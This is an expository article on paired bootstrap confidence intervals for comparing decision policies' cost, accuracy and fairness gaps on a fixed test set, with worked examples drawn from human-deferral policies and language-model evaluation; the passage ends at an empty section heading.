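# Bootstrap confidence intervals for comparing decision policies on a fixed test set

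## Decision policies, test sets and what a confidence interval describes

The bootstrap, introduced by Bradley Efron in 1979, is a method for estimating how much a figure computed from a sample would vary from one sample to another. A computer draws items at random from the existing sample, returning each one before the next draw, until it has a new data set of the original size. It recomputes the figure on this new set and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value.

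Analysts can use the bootstrap to compare different ways of making the same decisions. A hospital or bank, for example, might run two policies on the same past cases, for which the right answers are known, to see which is cheaper, more accurate or fairer. *Bootstrap Methods for the Cost-Sensitive Evaluation of Classifiers* (Margineantu and Dietterich, 2000) applied the bootstrap to classifiers whose mistakes carry costs, and researchers now use bootstrap intervals in work as varied as river forecasting and language model evaluation. The interval is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the past cases represent and on what the analyst took as given.

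### Test items and decision policies

A decision policy is a fixed rule, model or human-machine procedure that makes a decision on each case in the test set. "Fixed" means that its designers settled every part of it before they saw the test results, and that it does not learn or change during the test. A test item is one case in the test set, together with its correct answer and each policy's decision on it.

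In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang used days on the Columbia River between August and November as items. The correct answer for each day is whether the water rose above 18°C, a level that can harm migrating salmon. A classifier trained on earlier years predicts the answer from weather and river flow. They froze this classifier and compared several policies built around it on 1,208 test days. Some policies act on the prediction every day, while others pass doubtful days to an expert.

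The idea of letting a classifier decline doubtful cases goes back to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 rule has it withhold a decision when its confidence is low. In a later approach, "learning to defer", researchers train the classifier together with the rule for handing cases to an expert, taking into account the expert's accuracy and the cost of a review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reviews this line of work. How a policy reaches its decisions hardly matters for the statistical comparison, because each policy contributes one column of decisions, with one row per test item.

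### Cost, accuracy and the fairness gap

A cost table assigns a number to each combination of decision and correct answer, and to any human review. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of how to decide with such a table: estimate the probability of each possible answer, then take the decision with the lowest expected cost. Yu and colleagues assign 100 to missing a dangerous day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, and they call these figures illustrative. Without the option of review, a forecaster using this table should raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger, p, exceeds 3/103, or about 3%, because the expected cost of not raising it, 100p, is then greater than the expected cost of raising it, 3(1 − p).

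The average cost of a policy is its total cost on the test items divided by the number of items. On the river data, Chow's rule had an average cost of 0.416 per day, and a more elaborate policy with a learned estimate of error risk had an average cost of 0.567. Sending every day to the expert would have an average cost of exactly 1 if the expert never erred. Most of the difference between the two policies comes from reviews, because the elaborate policy sent 44% of days to the expert and Chow's rule sent 31%. A single extra missed day would add 100/1,208, or 0.083, to either average. That is a fifth of the average cost of Chow's rule, so a few rare items can strongly affect the result.

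Accuracy is the share of test items the policy decided correctly, and the error rate is the share it got wrong. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a rate such as error, approval or detection. If a lender wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 7% in another, the gap in wrongful refusals is 3 percentage points.

### An example with 1,000 cases

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 cases, 900 in group 1 and 100 in group 2. An error costs 10 and a human review costs 1. Policy A decides every case automatically and gets 120 wrong. Policy B sends 200 cases to a human, who decides them all correctly, and copies A on the other 800. A got 60 of those 200 cases wrong, so B makes only A's other 60 errors.

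| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a human | 0 | 200 |
| Errors in group 1 (900 cases) | 100 | 50 |
| Errors in group 2 (100 cases) | 20 | 10 |
| Total cost | 1,200 | 600 + 200 = 800 |
| Mean cost per case | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Error rate in group 1 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Error rate in group 2 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Fairness gap in error rates | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |

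Policy B does better than policy A on every measure. On the 60 cases where the human corrected A, policy B's cost was 1 instead of 10, a saving of 9 per case. On the other 140 reviewed cases, A was already right, so review added a cost of 1 per case without correcting anything. On the remaining 800 cases, the two policies made the same decisions at the same cost. The total saving is therefore 60 × 9 − 140 × 1 = 400, or 0.40 per case over the 1,000 cases. Because group 2 is much smaller than group 1, one more error raises its error rate by a full percentage point, compared with only 0.11 points for group 1.

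### Confidence intervals, coverage and independence

The target quantity is the true value that an interval is meant to contain, usually a policy's average result over the population the items came from. *What are confidence intervals?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a confidence interval in terms of repeated sampling. If many people sample the same population and each computes a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value.

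If 1,000 teams each collect their own 1,000 cases and compute a 95% interval for the mean cost of policy B, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true mean cost, though no team can tell whether its own does. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value. If only 900 do, coverage is 90%, which is lower than the stated 95%.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value in the long run. Once computed, a particular interval either contains the true value or does not, so it is wrong to say that it has a 95% chance of containing it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this mistake among 25 common misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed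 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group.

Greenland and colleagues also list the error, which people often make, of concluding that two results do not differ because their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet if the two true values were equal, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur in only about 3% of samples. To tell whether policy B is cheaper than policy A, we therefore need an interval for the difference in their costs.

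The 95% also depends on assumptions about how the test items were chosen, usually that they are independent. Two items are independent when the result on one gives no information about the result on the other beyond what the overall average already gives. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) studies a small decision-making model with a test set that breaks this assumption by design. Its 2,000 decisions come from 400 cases, each with five questions about a single document. A model that misreads an invoice may well get several of its five answers wrong. Neighbouring days on a river are related in a similar way. Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster, and a confidence interval for clustered items has to be calculated differently. In the 1,000-case example, the cases are independent unless a variation of the example groups them.

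### A fixed test set or a wider population

Suppose a manager asks only how the two policies did on these 1,000 cases. Both policies are deterministic, meaning that the same case always receives the same decision, and the human's 200 decisions are on record. Policy B cost 0.80 per case, and a second run would give the same figure, so there is no sampling uncertainty for a confidence interval to describe.

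*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a language model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its score is one half on every run, but an analyst who treats the problems as a random draw will still report a margin of error, about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 problems.

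The margin makes sense when the test cases represent a wider set of cases. An organisation choosing between A and B mostly wants to know what each would cost on future cases, and a different 1,000 cases would have produced a different number of errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a small example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Neither model's answers are random, but the number of correct answers still typically shifts by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better at questions of this type.

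In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) gave the two questions separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. The report is about the accuracy of language models, but the distinction applies equally to mean cost or a fairness gap.

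The choice between these targets changes the width of the interval. An interval for benchmark accuracy has to account only for variation in a system's answers to the same question, so its width is zero for a deterministic policy. An interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also account for the selection of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The most common calculation, based on the spread of scores across questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

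Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wrote the two sources of variation as a sum. Let s be the score on a randomly chosen item, x the average score that the policy would get if it answered that item over and over, and σ² the variance of those repeated answers. Then

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²],

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over items. The term Var(x) reflects the fact that some items are harder than others. It matters for generalized accuracy and drops out for benchmark accuracy. The term E[σ²] reflects randomness in the answers and matters for both, but it is zero when the policy is deterministic.

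Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the typical model, treating the resulting 495 answers as independent items gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. The correct intervals for the two targets therefore differed by a factor of roughly four. This was because most of the variation lay between problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical interval for new problems by only 14%. For differences between two models, however, Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more variation than the choice of questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar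 models and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference.

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should describe the fixed test set or the population behind it. Ye classes both comparing two models on the same problems and auditing a fixed collection of records as questions about a fixed benchmark. Wang accepts the fixed reading only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of important unsolved problems, and holds that most evaluations aim to measure an ability beyond the particular questions. Miller also treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. For decision policies intended for use, Wang and Miller's view is more suitable because the policies will be applied to new cases. The ordinary bootstrap suits this purpose because it resamples the items, which imitates collecting a new test set from the same population.

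That population can be hard to define, however. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems from a programming website, and they concede that these were all the problems from one short period, not a random sample from a larger set. They call treating them as a sample an "idealisation". A population of future cases may also differ from the one that supplied the test set. The river classifier was wrong on 7.3% of test days at its home station, but when Yu and colleagues applied it at ten other river stations, its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Nobody could have predicted this increase from an interval computed on the home station's data.

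### What the ordinary interval holds fixed

The ordinary bootstrap resamples only the test items. It holds the trained policy, its thresholds, the recorded responses and the cost table fixed, so the interval does not account for how any of them might have differed.

A model trained again, on other data or from another random starting point, would make somewhat different mistakes. *CodeLift* (2026), a study of ways to train programming models, trained each version of one of its models once and sampled eight attempts at every software issue in the test set. The researchers note that their intervals measure variation across issues "with the trained models and sampled attempts fixed". Such an interval can support the claim that one trained model beats another, but showing that one training method beats another would require several training runs of each. Yu and colleagues similarly say that an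 interval computed across 13 classifiers describes uncertainty about the test years, not about the choice of classifiers.

Thresholds raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Policy B needs a cut-off to pick out its 200 doubtful cases, and its designers presumably set it using earlier data. Nandakishore fitted thresholds for one version of the model on 200 cases, froze them, and measured the results on 200 others. The rule was meant to keep the error rate among automatically accepted decisions to at most 10%, but the rate exceeded 10% on the new cases. A confidence interval for that error rate describes only the thresholds that were fitted. Another 200 fitting cases would have produced different thresholds, with their own error rate. Tuning the thresholds on the test set is a separate and more serious problem.

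If the human reviewer's occasional mistakes are independent across cases, they add to the spread of results across items, and resampling the items accounts for them. This is why, as Zhou and colleagues observe, resampling problems with a single run each is enough to get an interval for new problems. Resampling cannot account for anything that all the recorded responses share. For example, one person may have reviewed all 200 cases, and a colleague might be less careful. If the reviewer had got 10 of the 200 wrong, the mean cost of policy B would have been 0.90. With 40 wrong, it would have been 1.20, the same as policy A. Yu and colleagues point out that many evaluations assume a perfect reviewer. In their simulations, the cost of their elaborate policy rose from 0.567 to 1.994 per day when the expert was right only 70% of the time.

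The "correct" answers are recorded responses as well. In Nandakishore's test set, they came from another AI model, averaged over three samples. A fresh sample from that model agreed with answers built from its other samples only 73.5% of the time. The 76.7% accuracy that Nandakishore measured is agreement with these recorded answers, and the interval around it describes that agreement too.

The cost table is a judgement about what matters, and test data cannot correct it. If an error in the 1,000-case example cost 3 instead of 10, policy A would cost 0.36 per case and policy B 0.38, reversing their ranking even though B still made half as many errors. The two policies break even when an error costs 3.33. On the river data, the elaborate policy cost slightly more than plain automation when a miss cost 5, and 78% less when a miss cost 100. If the costs are uncertain, it is better to repeat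 the whole comparison under several tables, with a new interval for each.

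## How the bootstrap interval is computed

To bootstrap a comparison of policies, an analyst treats the table of test items and decisions as if it were the whole population. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, illustrated the idea with a quantity that is always 0 or 1, such as whether a policy decided a case correctly. If a share x̄ of n observations are ones, the bootstrap variance of that share is exactly x̄(1 − x̄)/n, the textbook formula. Only a few statistics can be worked out algebraically like this. For the rest, Efron used a computer to draw the samples, and one of the paper's first applications was to a classifier's error rates.

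### The paired bootstrap, step by step

For n test items and two or more policies, the procedure is:

1. Compute every metric for every policy on the original test set, and subtract to get the observed differences.
2. Draw n row numbers at random from 1 to n, with replacement. The rows with these numbers form one resample. Some items appear several times, and on average about 37% of the items do not appear at all.
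3. Compute every metric for every policy on this resample, recounting group sizes and all other denominators.
4. Subtract one policy's value from the other's for each metric and store the results. Each stored difference is one replicate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B replicates of each difference. (B is the usual symbol for this number and has nothing to do with policy B.)
6. Sort the replicates of each difference and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

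The procedure is "paired" because all the policies share the resample drawn in step 2. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes this as drawing one set of item numbers and applying it to every method. Drawing a separate resample for each policy would lose the link between their decisions on the same item.

Drawing single rows also assumes that the items are independent. When they come in clusters, step 2 has to draw whole clusters. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how language models revise beliefs, drew whole stories because its 2,415 items came from only 221 stories.

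The computer might store the following values from two resamples of the 1,000-case example. The fairness gap is the error rate in group 2 minus the error rate in group 1.

| | Test set | Resample 1 | Resample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the human corrected policy A | 60 | 66 | 52 |
| Reviews of cases that policy A had right | 140 | 131 | 149 |
| Cases in group 2 | 100 | 108 | 94 |
| Corrected cases in group 2 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
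| Difference in mean cost, policy B minus policy A | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Difference in accuracy | +6.0 points | +6.6 points | +5.2 points |
| Change in the fairness gap | −4.4 points | −7.1 points | −1.3 points |

The first resample happens to contain more of the cases that the human corrected, so policy B looks better than it did on the test set. It looks worse in the second resample. The size of group 2 also changes, because step 2 does not fix it at 100.

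### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

For a difference in mean cost, the bootstrap interval can be checked against a formula. The standard error of a mean, its typical random error, is the standard deviation of the items divided by √n. In the example, the cost differences are −9 for 60 cases, +1 for 140 and 0 for 800. Their squares average (60 × 81 + 140 × 1)/1,000 = 5, so the variance is 5 − 0.40² = 4.84 and the standard deviation is 2.2. The standard error is 2.2/√1,000, or 0.070. The 95% interval is −0.40 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.54 to −0.26.

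The bootstrap offers several ways of getting from replicates to an interval. Write θ̂ for the difference on the original test set, θ* for a replicate, and q(p) for the value below which a share p of the replicates fall. The percentile interval, which step 6 produces, is

[q(0.025), q(0.975)].

The basic interval, or reverse percentile interval in Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, is

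[2θ̂ − q(0.975), 2θ̂ − q(0.025)].

The basic interval assumes that the replicates θ* vary around θ̂ in the same way that θ̂ varies around the true value θ. Suppose that most replicates lie between θ̂ − 0.14 and θ̂ + 0.13. Then θ̂ probably lies between θ − 0.14 and θ + 0.13, which puts θ between θ̂ − 0.13 and θ̂ + 0.14. The basic interval is therefore the percentile interval reflected around θ̂, and the two coincide when the replicates are symmetric around θ̂.

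The BCa interval (for "bias-corrected and accelerated"), which Efron published in 1987, reads the replicates at adjusted percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give each endpoint as

q(Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is −1.96 for the lower end of a 95% interval and +1.96 for the upper end. The bias correction z₀ is

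z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of replicates below θ̂),

which is zero when exactly half of them fall below. The acceleration a describes how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. To estimate it, the analyst leaves out each item in turn. If θ̂₍ᵢ₎ is the difference without item i, and θ̂₍·₎ is the average of these n values, then

Uᵢ = (n − 1)(θ̂₍·₎ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎) and a = Σ Uᵢ³ / (6 (Σ Uᵢ²)^(3/2)).

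If z₀ and a are both zero, the BCa interval is the percentile interval.

When a metric counts errors, many replicates equal θ̂ exactly. In the example, about 5% of resamples contain exactly 60 corrected cases and so repeat the observed accuracy difference. Counting only the replicates strictly below θ̂ would produce a bias correction where there is no bias, so the statistical program MedCalc adds half of the ties to the count.

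For the cost difference, z₀ and a both come to about −0.019. The BCa method then reads the 1.9th and 96.8th percentiles in place of the 2.5th and 97.5th. With enough replicates to make their random error negligible, the four intervals are:

| Method | 95% interval for the difference in mean cost |
|---|---|
| Formula for a mean | −0.54 to −0.26 |
| Percentile | −0.54 to −0.27 |
| Basic | −0.53 to −0.26 |
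| BCa | −0.55 to −0.27 |

The replicates have a slightly longer tail on the left, because a few extra cases worth −9 move the mean further than a few extra cases worth +1. The percentile interval keeps this longer left side, the basic interval moves it to the right, and the BCa interval extends it further left. For a mean over 1,000 items, the differences between the three intervals are trivial.

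The choice of method matters more with few observations or a very skewed statistic. DiCiccio and Efron computed a measure of spread from the blood-cell counts of 20 patients and drew 2,000 replicates, assuming normally distributed data. The observed value was 1.68, and 1,179 of the replicates fell below it, which makes z₀ 0.226. With an acceleration of 0.105, the 90% BCa interval ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of the replicates, or 1.10 to 3.18. The standard interval, 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed value, ran from 0.80 to 2.55, so it excluded values near 3 that the BCa interval included. Simulations with a known true value are needed to show which method comes closest to 95% coverage on a test set of realistic size.

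### Cost, accuracy and fairness on one test set

Policy B corrected 60 of policy A's errors and introduced none, so the difference in accuracy is 1 for 60 cases and 0 for the other 940. Because every difference is 0 or 1, as in Efron's example, the standard error of their mean is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. The interval for the gain in accuracy runs from 4.5 to 7.5 points.

The fairness gap requires a separate calculation for each group. Policy B lowered the error rate by 50/900, or 5.6 points, in group 1 and by 10/100, or 10 points, in group 2, with standard errors of 0.76 and 3.0 points. The gap therefore narrowed by 4.4 points. Because the groups contain different people, their variances add, and the standard error of the change is √(0.76² + 3.0²), or 3.1 points. The interval runs from a narrowing of 10.5 points to a widening of 1.6 points.

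| Difference, policy B minus policy A | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −0.40 | 0.070 | −0.54 to −0.26 |
| Accuracy | +6.0 points | 0.75 points | +4.5 to +7.5 points |
| Fairness gap | −4.4 points | 3.1 points | −10.5 to +1.6 points |

So the same 1,000 cases are enough to conclude that policy B is cheaper and more accurate, but not that it narrows the gap. The cost and accuracy estimates use all 1,000 cases, while the estimated change in the gap depends mostly on the 100 cases in group 2, which account for 94% of its variance, and in particular on the 10 that the human corrected.

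More cases from group 1 would hardly help. Even with unlimited cases from that group, the standard error would still be 3.0 points, and an estimate of −4.4 would be less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the rates stayed the same, about 200 cases from group 2 would be just enough to exclude zero. An analyst who cares about the gap should collect more cases from the smaller group, even if the overall interval for accuracy is narrow.

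This interval includes zero, but it also includes a small widening of the gap and a narrowing larger than policy A's whole gap of 8.9 points, so it does not show that the gap stayed the same.

### What pairing gains

Suppose the analyst had run the two policies on separate test sets of 1,000 cases each. Policy A's cost is 10 on 12% of cases and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 10.56. The variance of policy B's cost is 5.56. With independent test sets the variances add, and the standard error of the difference would be √((10.56 + 5.56)/1,000), or 0.127, compared with 0.070 for the paired comparison. Matching the paired precision would take about 3,300 cases per policy.

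The gain comes from cases on which both policies do well or badly together. Miller writes the paired variance as

Var(difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

In the example, the covariance between the two policies' costs is 5.64 (a correlation of 0.74), because policy B copies policy A on 800 cases, including 60 that A gets wrong. Pairing removes 70% of the variance. In Miller's example, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the reduction is a third. Policies built around a single classifier, as in deferral to a human, will often be more alike than two unrelated language models, so pairing will often help them more.

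When the policies ran on the same items, the unpaired formula is wrong because it omits the covariance between their scores. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) bootstrapped two wordings of a prompt independently because the model's responses to each example differed between them. That reason is weak, since two policies' responses nearly always differ and pairing requires only that the policies faced the same items. If both wordings used the same questions, a paired bootstrap would have been valid and probably more precise.

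Pairing requires the result on each item, which evaluators do not always publish. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) had to use an unpaired test on nine models because only their overall accuracies were public. Evaluators who release the result on each item allow later readers to run paired tests.

Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, call it incorrect to compare two means by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, even for independent samples. The check is even more misleading when the policies share their test items. If the example had only 250 cases, with all proportions unchanged, the interval for mean cost would be 0.80 to 1.60 for policy A and 0.51 to 1.09 for policy B. These intervals overlap widely, yet the paired interval for the difference would be −0.67 to −0.13, which excludes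 zero.

The overlap check sets too high a threshold for two reasons. First, two separate intervals fail to overlap only if the means differ by more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, which is 0.70 here. For independent samples, the right threshold is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 0.50. This is why Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, found that two independent 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, well below the usual 0.05. Second, the check ignores the correlation between the policies. Accounting for it lowers the threshold to 0.27. The observed difference of 0.40 exceeds only this last threshold, which is the correct one for policies tested on the same cases.

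### How many replicates to draw

Two analysts who bootstrap the same test set with different random numbers will get slightly different intervals. When the replicates are roughly normal, the standard error of a 95% endpoint due to this simulation is

√(0.025 × 0.975) / φ(1.96) × SE / √B ≈ 2.7 × SE / √B,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and SE is the standard error of the difference itself. The multiplier is large because few replicates fall in the tails. With 100 replicates, the 2.5th percentile depends on the two or three smallest.

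| Replicates | Random error of an endpoint | For mean cost | For the fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 SE | 0.019 | 0.83 points |
| 1,000 | 0.084 SE | 0.006 | 0.26 points |
| 2,000 | 0.060 SE | 0.004 | 0.18 points |
| 10,000 | 0.027 SE | 0.002 | 0.08 points |

The upper end of the fairness interval is +1.6 points, but with 100 replicates roughly one analyst in 40 would get a value below zero and report that policy B had narrowed the gap. With 10,000 replicates this is practically impossible. Many researchers fix the random seed, which lets others reproduce an interval exactly but does not reduce the random error in it.

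When the data are skewed, one endpoint of the interval has more random error from resampling than the other. Hesterberg bootstrapped the mean of 23 repair times from a telephone company, using 10,000 replicates, and got an interval of 10.09 to 25.40 hours. The random error was 0.066 at the lower endpoint and 0.141 at the upper, where the tail was longer. The normal approximation would have given about 0.11 for both.

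More replicates cannot make up for a small test set. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 replicates throughout but stresses that the sample size is still the number of test examples, which is only 45 for one benchmark. As the number of replicates, B, grows, the endpoints converge to the values that infinitely many resamples of those 45 examples would give. If the 45 are unusually easy, the interval will still be in the wrong place. Halving its width takes about four times as many test examples, whatever B is.

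Recommended values of B have risen as computers have become faster. Efron's 1979 experiments used 50 or 100 replicates per trial. By 1993 Efron was suggesting 200 for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval, and DiCiccio and Efron recommended about 2,000 for BCa intervals. This older advice was based on comparing simulation error with the much larger uncertainty from having only one sample. Hesterberg instead takes the data as given and argues that two people analysing them should not reach different conclusions by chance. He therefore wants a 95% probability that the share of the full bootstrap distribution beyond an endpoint is within 0.25 percentage points of the intended 2.5%, which takes about 15,000 replicates. He rounds this to 10,000 for routine work and recommends more for borderline results.

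Hesterberg also concedes that a small B does little harm to coverage on average, since some intervals come out too short and others too long. But Hesterberg compares using a small B to flipping a coin to choose between a 94% and a 96% interval. The long-run coverage may be right, but the endpoints vary for reasons unrelated to the data.

Recent studies of language models use between 1,000 and 10,000 bootstrap replicates. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation*, a guide to a widely used fairness library, suggests that about 100 can give reasonable estimates. Its example uses the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, which give an interval of about one standard error (SE) on either side of the estimate. With 100 replicates, the random error in each endpoint of that interval is 0.15 SE. The error is nearly twice as large for a 95% interval, so 100 replicates are too few. Resampling a test set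 of 1,000 rows takes so little time that there is no good reason to use only 100.

An analyst can also check whether B was large enough without drawing more bootstrap samples. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, split 2,000 replicates into ten groups of 200, recomputed the interval leaving out each group in turn, and estimated the simulation error from how much the endpoints varied. In their example, the error was small for the upper limits but "not so small" for the lower ones.

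### From replicates to p-values

Some readers want a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. Chandrahas's library includes a bootstrap test for this. It shifts the item differences so that their mean is exactly zero, which in the cost example means adding 0.40 to each, and then resamples the shifted values. If b of the B replicates are at least 0.40 from zero in either direction, the p-value is

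p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Hesterberg recommends adding the same 1 to the numerator and denominator for permutation tests, which shuffle labels instead of redrawing items. The added 1 counts the observed result among the possible outcomes, so the p-value can never be zero. The observed cost difference is almost six standard errors from zero, so 9,999 replicates would almost certainly include none as extreme, which would make the p-value 1/10,000. This value depends more on the number of replicates, B, than on the strength of the evidence, and a larger B would make it smaller.

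Other papers, including *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), compute the p-value from the unshifted paired differences by counting how many fall on the far side of zero. For the fairness gap, about 7.5% of replicates would show a wider gap under policy B. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.15, which agrees with the interval that includes zero. The other 92.5% is the share of resamples from one test set in which policy B narrows the gap. Interpreting it as the probability that policy B narrows the gap in the population would require further assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand.

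### When a formula is enough

Miller considers the bootstrap "unnecessary" for average scores unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The worked example supports this view for cost and accuracy, since four lines of arithmetic gave the same interval as thousands of resamples to within 0.01, without simulation error. Efron and Gong (1983) presented the bootstrap as a way to replace theoretical analysis with computing power, which is of little use when the theory is this simple.

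Dugas and Gadoury (2008), in *Pointwise Exact Bootstrap Distributions of Cost Curves*, reached a similar result starting from the bootstrap. A cost curve shows a classifier's expected cost under every combination of error costs and class proportions, so bootstrapping the whole curve requires resampling the test set and recomputing the cost at hundreds of points. They derived the mean and variance the replicates would have with infinitely many resamples. When two classifiers are compared, only the cases that exactly one of them gets wrong affect the difference in cost, because shared errors cancel.

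Their variance has three parts: variation among the positive cases (such as fraudulent transactions), variation among the negative cases, and variation in the mix of the two from one resample to the next. These add up to the ordinary variance of the item differences divided by n. Dugas and Gadoury then fitted a normal curve with this mean and variance, so their interval is in effect Miller's paired formula with n in place of n − 1. With 1,000 items, this changes the standard error by 0.05%.

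Their derivation also shows why it matters whether each resample keeps the original numbers of positive and negative cases, a choice a programmer might make by accident. If it does, the third part drops out, and the interval describes cost for a fixed class mix. An organisation that knows how common fraud will be may want this narrower interval, but one estimating the fraud rate from the same test set needs the interval that includes the third part.

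Dugas and Gadoury also warn against choosing a new best threshold within each resample. The resulting costs would be those of a user who could see the test cases before setting the threshold, which no real user can do. They kept each threshold fixed and assumed it was the best possible one.

Both approaches are unreliable when the test set contains almost no variation. At the extremes of a cost curve, the threshold can lie beyond every score in the test set, which makes the estimated variance zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe the same failure for small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a policy gets all 20 test items right, both the formula and the percentile bootstrap give an interval of zero width, the latter because every resample consists of 20 correct answers. The paper therefore recommends other methods for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items.

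Resampling is worth the trouble when a metric is not an average over items. In Hesterberg's comparison, 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure and 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure developed cardiovascular disease, a risk ratio of 2.10. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for equal risk. Applying the same formula to the logarithm of the ratio and converting back gives 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1, so the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The bootstrap percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70 whichever scale is used, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the replicates.

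Ratios arise constantly in comparisons of policies. F1, a common score for detecting rare cases, is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases correctly detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. No single item has an F1 of its own, and the denominator changes from one sample to the next. Approximate formulas exist, but they have to be derived for each new metric, whereas the bootstrap only requires the analyst to recompute the score. Recomputing can still go wrong in small ways. A resample may contain no examples of a rare category, which would change what an average over categories means. The researchers of *MuSeToM* prevented this by keeping the list of categories fixed across replicates.

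A formula works for some fairness gaps but not others. For the signed difference between two groups, a formula gave the interval from −10.5 to +1.6 points. If the gap is the largest group rate minus the smallest across six groups, the groups with the highest and lowest rates can change from one resample to the next, and no simple formula accounts for that. How the gap is measured can also matter more than how its interval is computed. In the example, the ratio of the two groups' error rates is 1.8 under both policies (20% to 11.1%, and 10% to 5.6%), so policy B did not reduce the disparity by that measure.

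The bootstrap also makes it easy to compute intervals for many metrics at once. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) drew 1,000 resamples of 1,755 cases and recomputed every metric for every model on each one. The same procedure can produce an interval for any quantity that combines several results, such as the break-even error cost of 3.33, which is the number of reviews divided by the number of corrected errors. Its 95% interval is about 2.7 to 4.2. A manager who is unsure whether an error costs 10 can see that policy B would still cost less at 5, but that at 3 the test set is not enough to determine which policy costs less.

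## Mathematical theory when test items are independent

The bootstrap treats the test set as the population, so the observed difference θ̂ takes the place of the true difference θ, and each replicate θ* takes the place of θ̂. The spread of θ* around θ̂ therefore estimates the spread of θ̂ around θ.

Suppose that in the population behind the 1,000-case example, the human corrects policy A on 6.5% of cases, rather than the 6% in the test set, and still reviews another 14% needlessly. The true difference in mean cost is then −0.445, and the true standard error is 0.072. The replicates centre on −0.40, which is off by 0.045, but their standard error of 0.070 is off by only 0.002. This is why Hesterberg warns against using the bootstrap to improve an estimate.

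### Conditions for consistency

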